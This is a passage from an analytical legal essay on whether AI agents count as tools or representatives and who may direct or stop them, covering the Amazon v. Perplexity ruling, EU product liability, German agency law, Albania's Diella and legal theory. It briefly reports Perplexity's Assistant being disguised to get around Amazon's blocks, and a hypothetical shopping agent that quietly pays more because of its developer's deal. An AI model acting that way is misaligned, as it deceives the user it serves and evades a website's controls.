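The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and federal law defines "whoever" to include individuals and various kinds of company. The panel concluded that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it couldn't be the one who had accessed Amazon's computers.

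That left two candidates, the shopper and Perplexity, and calling the Assistant a tool did not settle the choice between them. Amazon could accept the label and still say that the Assistant was Perplexity's tool. It had argued something close to this in the lower court, saying that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025).

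To decide who was accessing Amazon, the panel looked at how the software was connected. The Supreme Court had held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that accessing a computer means entering it or a particular part of it. The panel drew the technical facts from a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, had filed with Mozilla and others. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it, only the browser asks Amazon's server for a page. Once the page is on the user's screen, the Assistant analyses it and passes information to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The panel therefore held that the user accesses Amazon, "with the help of the Assistant".

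The panel also considered that Congress had aimed the CFAA at hackers. Because the statute carries criminal penalties, the judges read any ambiguity against liability, and they worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim failed as well. That state's statute defines access more broadly, but it too depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes them as writing that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

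The tool label thus hurt Air Canada in *Moffatt* but helped Perplexity in *Perplexity*. Air Canada was responsible because the chatbot was part of its website. Perplexity escaped responsibility, at least for now, because the Assistant was the shopper's tool. Both outcomes make sense on their facts, but nobody could have predicted them from the word "tool" alone.

### What the ruling left open

The judges decided only what "access" means under the hacking statutes, on the evidence before them at an early stage of the lawsuit. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Perplexity might still be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

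The panel also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be "accessing" a website. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) expects this question to matter more as AI agents become more autonomous. The panel did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation, because it had already found that Perplexity wasn't the one accessing the site.

After the ruling, several parties could still stop the Assistant from shopping on Amazon. A shopper could close it, Perplexity could stop sending it instructions, and Amazon could block it if Amazon could detect it. Wu points out that Amazon's terms also let it terminate the account of anyone who directs an AI agent in breach of those terms, though nothing in the court record suggests that Amazon had done so to any of the Assistant's users. But on that record, Amazon could no longer use hacking law to make Perplexity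 keep the Assistant out.

Amazon's remaining options put more pressure on its own customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue users under the hacking statutes or on other grounds. He sees no easy answer. Website owners need legal power to fend off hostile traffic, but they tend to claim more power than they need. If every site can write its own rules about software, people may break them without knowing.

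Goldman is also uneasy about the panel's line between user and provider. He recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which, as he understands the murky facts, a software company gave ticket brokers a program for buying up tickets and helped the program avoid being blocked. Ticketmaster won against the software company. If only the broker who runs the program acts, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued the brokers instead. If the company's help made it responsible, Perplexity's help could at some point make Perplexity responsible too. Goldman calls that line undefined and "currently invisible".

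On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit turned down a further bid by Amazon and left the August ruling in place. Amazon then amended its complaint to allege that Perplexity had told the appeal court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. At a hearing in November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*. On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). The Assistant is still a tool after these developments, but the August ruling rested on a description of how the software works. If that description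 is wrong or incomplete, a court could reach a different answer about whose tool it is.

### Asking whose errand it was

Wilson Sonsini advises companies that operate AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their product visits. That is sensible legal advice, but it suggests a weakness in the test. A company might be able to change who "accessed" a website by moving part of its software from one computer to another, without changing what the software does.

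Wu makes this objection at length. Many AI agents already run on the provider's machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. Two shoppers could ask for the same tube of toothpaste and get it in the same way, one using a program like Comet and the other using a program like ChatGPT agent. Yet the law might treat the first shopper as the visitor to Amazon and the second shopper's AI company as the visitor.

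Wu's own test is whose errand the software was running. If the software followed the user's directions, a court would presume that the provider shared the user's permission to enter the website. The website's operator could rebut that presumption by showing that the provider had used the visit for its own ends. On the evidence so far, Wu thinks the Assistant was on the shopper's errand, even when Perplexity disguised it to get around Amazon's blocks.

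The proposal has some support in earlier cases. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for Oracle's own licensed customers. Oracle's terms prohibited the method, but the Ninth Circuit held that using it didn't violate California's hacking statute, because downloading the materials was generally permitted. In *Van Buren*, a police sergeant searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money, which his department's policy forbade. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to search the database. Wu argues that a shopper entitled to enter an Amazon account likewise doesn't lose that right by choosing the wrong software.

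Wu's test seems better than one based on the location of a server, because it depends on something that matters to the people involved. But it would be harder to apply because, as Wu admits, the website never sees the user's instructions. Wu replies that the website can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence in litigation. That takes time and money, and some errands will serve both the user and the AI company. For example, the Assistant might buy the toothpaste the shopper wanted while Perplexity also keeps a record of the prices to improve its own shopping service. Wu's exception would cover the record-keeping, but the website would first have to find out about it.

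The errand test also has little to do with safety. An assistant that follows its user's directions could still overload a website or leak a password. Wu leaves those problems to technical blocks and to other areas of law, such as contract and privacy. The test draws on the law of agency to determine whose tool the software is, but it doesn't cover when somebody else should be able to stop it.

### Makers, updates and recalls

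The law treats many tools as products, and product law places duties on the companies that make them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or a remote server. It covers AI systems but excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The revised rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt them into national law. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so the date the vendor put the hospital's system into service could decide which rules apply.

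Under the directive, a maker is liable if its defective product causes certain kinds of harm, even if the maker wasn't careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the 1985 rules, a maker could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This defence suited products that stay the same after release better than software, which may change every week.

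Under the revised directive, a maker therefore keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, either directly or through someone else. While it has that control, it can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after release if the cause was an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider a product's ability to go on learning after its release. A vendor that can change the purchasing system overnight remains answerable for more of what the system does than one that can't.

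Classifying software as a product brings its vendor under the directive, but how long the vendor stays responsible depends on what it can still do to the software. This supports the functional view. A defender of labels could fairly reply that a legislature had to classify software as a product first. That classification also ended a long argument about whether the old directive covered software.

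The directive would help a patient more than the hospital. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for some damage to property and data. The hospital couldn't use it to claim for gloves it didn't want. But if a defect in the system made it order the wrong strength of a drug and this harmed a patient, the patient could sue the maker. A patient with a plausible claim could also ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, which might include the system's logs, even though the patient neither owns nor uses the tool.

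The directive applies after an injury, however, and gives nobody the power to stop a product. Recall powers come from separate safety legislation. The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, for example, lets national authorities order companies to withdraw or recall dangerous products that it covers. It defines a recall as an effort to get products back from the people who have them, but the hospital has nothing to send back if the software runs on the vendor's servers. Under the EU's AI Act, recalling an AI system can also mean taking it out of service or disabling it. An authority can use such a power without owning the tool, even if the owner wants to keep using it.

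### Does the word keep people responsible?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gave the best-known moral argument for tool language in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, and she argued that robots are not persons. She held that people are fully responsible for robots because they design, build, own and operate them, and determine their goals either directly or by deciding how they will learn. She concluded that people should not describe robots as persons or give them legal or moral responsibility. Otherwise, owners and makers could shift blame onto machines, and people might give machines the time and care they owe to one another.

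Air Canada's argument in *Moffatt* is a good example of what worried Bryson, because an airline that could blame its chatbot would have less reason to correct it. Her argument is also a strong reason to distrust any proposal that makes software answerable for harm it can't pay for. But it only establishes that some person must be responsible. The shopper, Perplexity and Amazon would all qualify, and she gives no rule for choosing among them.

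Part of the argument concerns the effects of language. Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested some of these in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), after a portrait made with AI sold for $432,500 at Christie's. People who saw the AI as more humanlike gave it more of the responsibility for the picture. In a further experiment, participants read a story about AI art that described the system as either a tool or an agent. The wording changed how humanlike the system seemed and how participants divided responsibility among the people involved. They assigned the artist more responsibility when the system was described as a tool.

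Later experiments measured different outcomes and found mixed effects. In 2022 Markus Langer and colleagues ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which they gave decision-making systems different names, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The names affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some in humanlike terms and some in plainer ones. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the products with humanlike descriptions. The kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording alone.

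These results give Bryson modest support. Wording can change who gets blame and credit, at least among members of the public reading short descriptions, but its effects on trust depend on the setting. Judges, unlike the participants, hear arguments from both sides and have to give reasons. The researchers asked about credit, blame and trust, but someone could think that an artist deserves all the credit for a picture and still want the software company to be able to shut the program down.

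### Whose tool is the purchasing system?

A hospital that owns an infusion pump can unplug it, but it probably doesn't own its purchasing system in the same way. The developer owns the model, the vendor owns the software built on it and perhaps rents the servers, and the supplier owns the website where the orders arrive. The hospital has a subscription, an account and a bank balance. It can close its account, but ownership gives it no right to cancel an order waiting on the vendor's servers.

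The same ownership lets the vendor and the developer stop the system when the hospital wants it to keep running. If the vendor switches off its servers the night before an insulin delivery, it is switching off its own property, and the hospital has at best a claim for breach of contract, as it would against an agent that abandoned the job.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning wouldn't make things much clearer, even if the hospital were in California. The hospital would probably be the one entering the supplier's website if the system worked through a browser on the hospital's computers, but it might be the vendor if the vendor's servers logged in directly. The vendor could switch between these designs over a weekend, perhaps without telling anyone, and the same patients would still need the same insulin and the same pharmacist would still be the first to notice a problem.

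Split ownership also makes it harder to know whether an off switch has worked. In a proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026, two Comet users allege that the browser kept sending Perplexity the addresses of pages they visited after they had turned off a setting that controlled access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that no court has ruled on the allegations. Still, a hospital could face a similar problem if it clicked "off" and saw the button turn grey while the vendor's servers kept sending orders scheduled earlier. The hospital would need access to the vendor's records to find out.

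People still call a construction crane a tool when it belongs to one company and is on hire to another, with an operator who may work for a third. But the companies divide control of the crane by contract, and safety rules add powers that don't depend on those contracts. In the United States, federal rules for construction cranes require the operator to obey a stop signal no matter who gives it.

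## If it is called a representative, whose instructions count?

Calling the purchasing system the hospital's representative puts the hospital in charge only if the system resembles a sales representative. Guardians, trustees and lawyers also act for other people, but the rules about who controls them differ greatly.

### Four roles

A woman who signs a power of attorney so that her son can run her bank account can still tell him which bills to pay and dismiss him whenever she likes. In England, a lasting power of attorney can continue after she becomes unable to make decisions. By then she can't revoke it herself, but the Court of Protection can if her son abuses the role.

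A guardian has control over a child, and the child cannot dismiss the guardian. Section 107 of the German Civil Code (translated in the University of Texas School of Law's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*) requires a child of seven or older to get the consent of a "statutory representative", usually a parent, for any declaration that does more than give the child a legal advantage. The child can accept a gift without consent but can't buy a bicycle on credit. Since 2023, however, German law has normally required an adult's court-appointed custodian to follow the adult's wishes.

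A trustee holds property for the benefit of others and has to use independent judgement in managing it. In English law, the beneficiaries generally can't dictate how a trustee uses discretion, although adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the property can end the trust. A lawyer has to follow the client's instructions on some matters but not others. The American Bar Association's model rules let the client set the aims of a case and dismiss the lawyer at any time, but forbid the lawyer to lie to the court even if the client asks.

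| Role | Who gives instructions | Who may dismiss | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney under a power of attorney | The person who granted the power, while able to decide | The same person, while able to decide; otherwise a court | Mainly that person; later a court or public office |
| Guardian of a child | Nobody day to day; the guardian judges the child's interests | A court | A court or public agency |
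| Trustee | The trust document sets the terms; beneficiaries usually can't give orders | A court, or whoever the trust document or a statute names | Courts, usually after a beneficiary complains |
| Lawyer | The client on aims; the lawyer on most of the means | The client | Courts and professional regulators |

Much of this variety comes from how the authority arises. *Authority of Agents* (Kleinschmidt, 2012) distinguishes authority that a principal grants from authority that the law confers regardless of what the represented person wants. Several continental systems apply the same rules of representation to both, so "representative" covers a parent and often a company director, as well as a buyer appointed by a principal. English law has no such general category. So a German lawyer and an English lawyer could agree that the purchasing system "represents" the hospital but have different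 relationships in mind.

### Messengers and representatives

German law also distinguishes a representative from a messenger. If the hospital's purchasing manager writes "200 boxes of gloves from Meyer at 6 euros" and a porter delivers the note, the porter is a messenger carrying the manager's declaration. If the manager says "get us some gloves" and the porter picks the supplier and the price, the porter is a representative and makes their own declaration. Schuster, in *The principles of German civil law*, notes that English speakers often call both agents.

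Under section 164 of the Civil Code, when a representative acts within their authority and makes a declaration in the principal's name, the declaration takes effect directly for and against the principal. So the hospital, not the porter, owes Meyer the money.

In German law, a messenger needs no legal capacity, so even a small child can be one. A representative needs at least limited capacity under section 165, as translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, so a child of seven could buy the gloves. One reason to allow this is that the contract binds the hospital, which chose to send a child.

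Under Section 179, a representative who acts without authority must perform the contract or pay damages if the principal refuses to approve it. Representatives with limited capacity are generally exempt. If the seven-year-old orders a scanner instead of gloves and the hospital refuses it, the supplier can't recover from either of them. A supplier who dealt with an AI representative would be in much the same position, since software has no assets. German law allows for representatives who never pay for exceeding their authority, but the people who deal with them bear the loss.

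Whether the system is a messenger or a representative also affects whose knowledge counts. A court considers what the sender knew if a messenger was used, but under section 166 it considers what a representative knew. However, a principal who gave specific instructions can't rely on the representative's ignorance of something the principal knew. Suppose the supplier emails the purchasing system to say that one batch of gloves tears easily, nobody at the hospital reads the email, and the system orders the batch. Under section 442, a buyer who knows of a defect when making the contract loses the usual remedies for it. The hospital would probably keep its remedies if the system were a messenger, but it could lose them if the system were a representative and a court treated processing an email as knowing what was in it.

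Under Section 168, the underlying relationship, such as an employment contract, determines when the authority ends. The principal can also revoke the authority while that relationship continues, unless the relationship implies otherwise. Kleinschmidt reports that in Germany even an authority the principal has made irrevocable can end for a good reason, while in France a revocation without a good reason may take effect but leave the principal liable.

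The hospital can revoke the authority by notifying either the representative or the third party concerned. This is useful with software, because the hospital could end the system's authority to buy from one supplier by writing to that supplier, and no court would have to decide when a program has received notice. If the hospital originally told the supplier that the system could buy for it, section 170 requires it to notify the supplier anyway.

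### Where do AI systems fit?

German courts have so far attributed a computer's declarations to its user. In a 2012 case about an online flight booking, the Federal Court of Justice said that the declaration came from the person or company using the computer system to communicate, not from the system. That reasoning suits software that applies its user's rules. It is less convincing for a purchasing system that chooses a supplier its user has never heard of, because the user made no decision about that supplier for the system to pass on.

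The German law firm HÄRTING writes in *When AI agents and agentic AI go shopping* that such a system does what a representative does, but that section 165 requires some legal capacity and an AI has none of its own. Gunther Teubner has proposed giving software agents partial legal capacity, only enough to represent their users. Kolt reports that Samir Chopra and Laurence White, and separately Lauren Scholz, have suggested treating AI agents as "constructive agents", to which courts would apply agency rules without finding a true agency.

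Litigants have chosen labels to suit their cases. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a cryptocurrency dispute that Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, a glitch on Quoine's exchange let a customer's trading program sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt* points out that Quoine and Air Canada both wanted software to be treated as more than a tool, Quoine so that the program's knowledge would count as the customer's, and Air Canada so that it could disown what its chatbot had said. Quoine lost. The court looked at the programmer's knowledge, because the program simply did what he had written it to do. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a system built on a language model, whose programmers don't write out its decisions in advance.

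*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes that EU law attribute an AI agent's acts by default to whoever deploys it, with exceptions when the other party acts in bad faith or the agent has obviously exceeded its authority. This avoids having to classify the agent as a messenger or a representative. The European Law Institute's model rules for consumers' digital assistants start from a similar premise.

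Hacker and Holweg would combine this with a list of transactions that AI agents may not conclude at all, or may conclude only with extra safeguards, such as selling core assets or making commitments above perhaps a million euros. The idea comes partly from German commercial law, under which even a manager with a general power to represent a business can't sell its land without special permission. They also propose a "traffic light" that would show how much authority an AI agent has, using colours for people and certificates for other software. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, could have displayed authority to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant discounts, and its statement about the discount would then have had no effect.

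As with apparent authority, internal limits would not bind outsiders who had no reason to know of them, so the hospital would have to publish its 50,000-euro limit in the certificate. This is a sensible way to decide whether the hospital owes money for an order, even if the system isn't really a representative, but it doesn't decide who should oversee the system. Hacker and Holweg cover human oversight in a separate part of their paper, where the requirements depend on how risky the use is.

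### Delegates and trustees

Politicians and political theorists have disagreed about whether representatives must follow their voters' instructions. In 1774 Edmund Burke, newly elected to Parliament for Bristol, spoke after a fellow member who had accepted that voters could instruct him. Burke told the voters that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he gives it up for their opinion. Political theorists call a representative who follows instructions a delegate and one who decides independently a trustee. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin argued that neither view was complete, and that representatives have to act on their own judgement in the interests of the people they represent but shouldn't be persistently at odds with those people's wishes without a good explanation.

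Germany uses both models in its federal legislature. Its constitution frees members of the Bundestag from orders and instructions, while members of the Bundesrat vote as their state governments direct.

Burke refused to take instructions from voters, but they could still dismiss him. By 1780 he had angered Bristol by supporting freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, and he withdrew from the election when he saw that he would lose. Similarly, a hospital might reasonably want an AI system that uses its own judgement about suppliers, because staff don't have time to compare forty kinds of glove, but that gives the hospital no reason to give up its power to shut the system down. Pitkin's demand for an explanation suggests that a system with more discretion should also keep better records.

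### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to a piece of software called Diella. It had started as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's public services website. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the state's information technology agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Rama said that Diella would award all public tenders and make them free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, written at the time of the appointment, notes that the government had given no details of how humans would oversee Diella.

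According to press accounts, the president's decree makes Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. If so, a human member of the government answers for Diella, much as he would have if it had stayed a chatbot.

A lawsuit provides the best evidence of what Diella's cabinet title changed. The actress Anila Bisha, who lent Diella her face and voice, says she agreed only to their use on e-Albania. She sued the Council of Ministers, the prime minister, a private company and the technology agency, but not Diella, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that she wanted a million euros and an immediate suspension. A court in Tirana refused the suspension but let the case go ahead. Her claim rests on her contract and the protection of her personal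 data, neither of which comes from Diella's title.

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that in September 2026, a year after the appointment, the technology agency was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. If the allegation is true, using software that can't take a bribe offers little protection, because the people who maintain it can still be bribed. Rama was still promoting Diella that month. In a speech to the UN General Assembly, reported in Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he described it as an "instrument" of artificial intelligence, which is probably a more accurate word than "minister".

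### Loyal AI

All of these roles require loyalty, so asking for loyalty might seem to avoid the differences between them. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The shopper gets what she asked for within her budget and may never learn of the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

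Several scholars want developers to design against such conflicts. Anthony Aguirre and three co-authors introduced the idea of "AI loyalty" in a 2020 paper. A system is loyal, in their sense, to the extent that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible and puts users' interests first. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman turned the law of fiduciaries, people who must act loyally and carefully for someone else, into a procedure for designers and auditors. The designer studies the setting, identifies the system's principals and their best interests, and builds the system to serve those interests with suitable care. *AI Agents and the Law* adds that an AI agent should disclose whom it acts for, so that sellers know who they are dealing with.

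Mik, in her Jotwell review of Kolt, doubts that loyalty is the right word for software and suggests that "sloppy prompts" or bad programming might describe the problem better. She has a point about the software, but the company behind it can have a conflict of interest, and the law already has rules for that. Section 181 of the German code stops a representative from making a contract between two principals it represents, unless otherwise permitted. If the vendor ran the glove supplier's sales as well as the hospital's purchasing, this rule would be a good model for requiring the hospital's consent.

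Loyalty doesn't settle who may stop the system. A lawyer and a child's guardian both owe loyalty to the people they serve, but a client can dismiss the lawyer, while a child can't dismiss the guardian. Benthall and Shekman's procedure would help a designer find out whose interests count, but the designer could complete every step and still not know whether to give those people an off switch.

Loyalty to the user also doesn't protect other people. Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that an assistant can go wrong by favouring its user too much over the rest of society, or by favouring its developer over its user. A lawyer's duty to the court addresses a similar problem, and the law lets judges and regulators enforce that duty even when the client is happy.

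### Whom does the purchasing system represent?

If the hospital's system is a representative, it is most like an attorney under a power of attorney, because the hospital chose it, gave it a task and can withdraw that task. But the vendor could truthfully advertise the same software as representing patients' interests, since patients need the supplies. Described that way, it would look more like a guardian, and the hospital's instructions would matter less than somebody's judgement of what the patients needed. A court would have to decide whom the system represented, and on what terms, before anyone could use the label to work out who was in charge.

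The represented party can also disappear. If the hospital becomes insolvent, many legal systems end its representatives' authority, but the software may keep placing orders until someone closes the account. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls an AI agent an "orphan" if its deployer has died, dissolved or can no longer be identified. Nobody would be left to instruct an orphaned purchasing system, so the vendor or a court would need authority from another source to shut it down.

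Even while the hospital is open, its interests may differ from those of its suppliers. Suppose that, to avoid running out of sterile dressings, the system reserves the same delivery with five suppliers every week and cancels four at the last moment, as their terms allow. The system is serving the hospital loyally and following its instructions, but one supplier, a small firm, keeps throwing away dressings it can't resell in time. The firm can change its terms but, as in agency law, it can't dismiss the hospital's representative. The hospital can, but has little reason to.

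## Can a legal category justify a right, or does it only report one?

If the supplier with the wasted dressings asks why it can't stop the purchasing system, a lawyer may answer that the system represents the hospital, not its suppliers. The lawyer has then stated the law without explaining why it gives that power to the hospital and not to the firm that is losing money. Between the 1930s and the 1950s, the legal theorists Felix Cohen, Alf Ross and H. L. A. Hart examined how lawyers derive rights from categories, and each concluded that the category contributes less than lawyers tend to assume.

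### Cohen and the soap brand

Cohen was an American legal realist, one of a group of scholars who studied what courts did more than the concepts courts used to explain it. Cohen (1935), in *Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach*, attacked the reasoning judges used to protect brand names. The judges argued that a firm creates something of value when it advertises a word until customers respond to it, that a thing of value is property, and that owners deserve protection from people who would take their property. They concluded that rival firms may not use the word.

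Cohen replied that a word like "Palmolive" has value only because courts protect it. If every soap maker could print it on its wrappers, the word would be worth no more to any one firm than a convenient size of packet. He added that the circular argument works equally well in reverse, since a court that refused protection would make the word worthless and could then give its worthlessness as the reason for refusing. Because the argument supports both results, it can't be a reason for choosing between them.

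Cohen allowed that protecting brand names might be justified, but he thought courts had never tried to show that it was. Calling brand names property let courts avoid asking whether sellers might run short of attractive words, or whether brand names help shoppers buy wisely.

It is circular in the same way to argue that the hospital may direct its purchasing system because the system is its agent, since being its agent partly means being subject to its direction. The argument from "tool" is also circular, but it relies on ownership. It says that the vendor may switch off the software because the vendor owns it, but owning the software partly means being entitled to switch it off and keep others out.

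But not every argument from a label is circular. A lawyer who infers the hospital's power of revocation from its control reaches a new conclusion. That inference depends on a rule connecting the two, and Cohen would ask what purpose the rule serves.

### Ross and the islanders

The Danish legal philosopher Ross made a similar point in "Tû-Tû", an essay published in Danish in 1951 and in English in 1957. *On tû-tû* (Brożek, 2015) sets out the argument step by step. Ross invented a tribe, the Noît-cif, in which a person who meets his mother-in-law, kills a totem animal or eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû", and anyone who is tû-tû must go through a purification ceremony.

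Ross looked for something that "tû-tû" could refer to and concluded that it refers to nothing. If it means "has done one of the forbidden things", then the rule that whoever eats the chief's food is tû-tû adds nothing. If it means "must go through the purification ceremony", then the rule that whoever is tû-tû must go through the ceremony adds nothing. And if the word has the first meaning in the first rule and the second meaning in the second, nobody can combine the rules to conclude that a person who ate the chief's food must go through the ceremony.

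The word is still useful because it reduces the number of rules. Suppose a person who is tû-tû is also unfit to fight or hunt. With the word, the islanders need three rules for how someone becomes tû-tû and three for what follows. Without it, they need nine rules to pair each cause with each consequence. In general, *m* causes and *n* consequences need *m* + *n* rules with a linking word and *m* × *n* without one. Ross thought "ownership" worked the same way. People acquire it by purchase, inheritance or winning a bet, and it leads to rights to use, sell or destroy a thing, but he thought there was nothing else between those causes and those rights.

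"Agent" links the fact that the vendor has agreed to act for the hospital, under the hospital's control, to consequences that include the vendor's duty to obey and the hospital's power to revoke. "Tool" links the fact that somebody used a thing to the user's responsibility for its use and freedom to throw it away. Without these words, people would have the same rights, but lawyers would need a much longer list of rules. When the hospital says it may dismiss the vendor "because the vendor is our agent", the word stands for the facts of their deal and a rule about such deals, but it doesn't show that the rule is a good one.

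Brożek objects that Ross's argument proves too much. If lions, tigers and albino animals are totem animals, and the tribe must worship totem animals, then by Ross's reasoning "totem animal" would refer to nothing. The same would be true of "food" if there were a custom of sharing it. The objection seems right but matters little here. "Agent" may well refer to a real kind of relationship, but the consequences of being an agent still come from rules, and people can still ask for the reasons behind those rules.

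### Hart and the card game

In his inaugural lecture at Oxford, *Definition and theory in jurisprudence*, Hart (1953) thought lawyers went wrong by asking what a right or a corporation is, as if each word named an object they could find and describe. Nino (1992) explains in *Rights* that Hart recommended analysing the whole statements in which such words appear. Hart gave the example of a "trick" in a card game. People explain the word by describing the rules rather than by pointing at the cards. The rules give a point to whoever plays the highest card, and that player has then "taken a trick".

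On this approach, it is useful to ask when somebody can correctly say "the vendor is the hospital's agent". They can if a legal system with rules of agency is in force and the vendor and hospital have made the kind of arrangement those rules cover. The speaker is then drawing a conclusion from the rules, as a cricket umpire does when giving a batsman out.

Hart is less critical of legal labels than Cohen or Ross, because he thinks statements that apply them can be true. His account also helps show when a label counts as a reason. If a judge who accepts the rules of agency asks why the hospital may dismiss the vendor, "because it is our agent" is a good answer. It is a poor answer to a legislator deciding whether those rules should cover AI systems, just as "he was out" is a poor answer to someone who wants to change the rules of cricket. Many arguments about AI agents are about what the rules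 should cover, even when they take place in court.

### Testing the labels

One test of the classification view is whether the same label always comes with the same rules of control. If it doesn't, knowing the label is not enough to know who is in charge. The vendor and the bank are both called agents, but the hospital can revoke the vendor's authority to buy gloves and cannot revoke the bank's power to sell its medicines. Similarly, a spaniel and a lion are both property, but lions are much more dangerous, so British law treats them differently. Anyone may keep a spaniel, but keeping a lion requires a licence, and the local council can seize a lion kept without one.

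A rule that applies under every label doesn't depend on any of them. A British driver must stop for a uniformed police officer whether the driver owns the car, has hired it or has stolen it. American contract law treats software in a similar way. Congress calls a program that makes contracts an "electronic agent", while the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant a tool. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) points out that under the statute, such a program's action binds a person only if it is "legally attributable" to them, and that courts must decide when it is. Whether the hospital owed money for the gloves would depend on that decision, whether the program was called an agent or a tool.

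Roman law provides an older example of both patterns. It classed enslaved people as things that their masters owned. This was a terrible wrong, and it also left merchants unsure whom they could sue when they dealt with slaves who ran their masters' shops and ships. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how the law dealt with this. A master could give a slave a fund to manage, called a *peculium*. The master was fully liable for contracts the slave made on the master's orders, but liable only up to the fund's value for contracts that merely concerned the fund. The slave's status was the same in both cases, so the difference in liability came from what the master had authorised.

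Roman lawyers also applied the same rules to people of different status. A father was liable up to the value of his son's *peculium*, although the son was a free citizen. Anyone who appointed a shop manager was fully liable for the manager's business contracts, whether the manager was enslaved or free. An owner who wanted to limit this liability had to put up a notice. The jurist Ulpian said it should be easy to read, in plain view outside the shop, and in Greek or Latin depending on the place. The hospital would take a similar precaution by writing to its suppliers.

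The legal category of slave determined whether a slave had claims against the master. The master could take back the fund, and the slave had no legal right to object. But other rules determined the master's liability to merchants.

A defender of labels can divide the categories until each has exactly one rule of control, for example into revocable and irrevocable agents or harmless and dangerous property, but such narrow labels predict control well because they repeat the rule. "Revocable agent" then just means an agent whose authority the principal can revoke, so using the label to justify that power is the circular reasoning Cohen described. Broad labels have a meaning independent of the rule, but they predict control badly.

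### Who counts as a worker?

Employment lawyers have long argued over whether a category's meaning is fixed or depends on the purpose of the statute that uses it. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), Uber's contracts described its London drivers as independent businesses and Uber as their booking agent. The drivers wanted the minimum wage and paid holidays, which British statutes give to "workers". The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled in their favour.

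Lord Leggatt, who gave the judgment, started from the purpose of the statutes, which is to protect people who have little say over their pay and conditions because they depend on whoever they work for. If courts started from the written contract instead, the stronger party could word it to avoid the statutes. He concluded that the drivers were workers because Uber set the fares and the contract terms, logged drivers off if they turned down too many trips, and kept them from building their own relationships with passengers.

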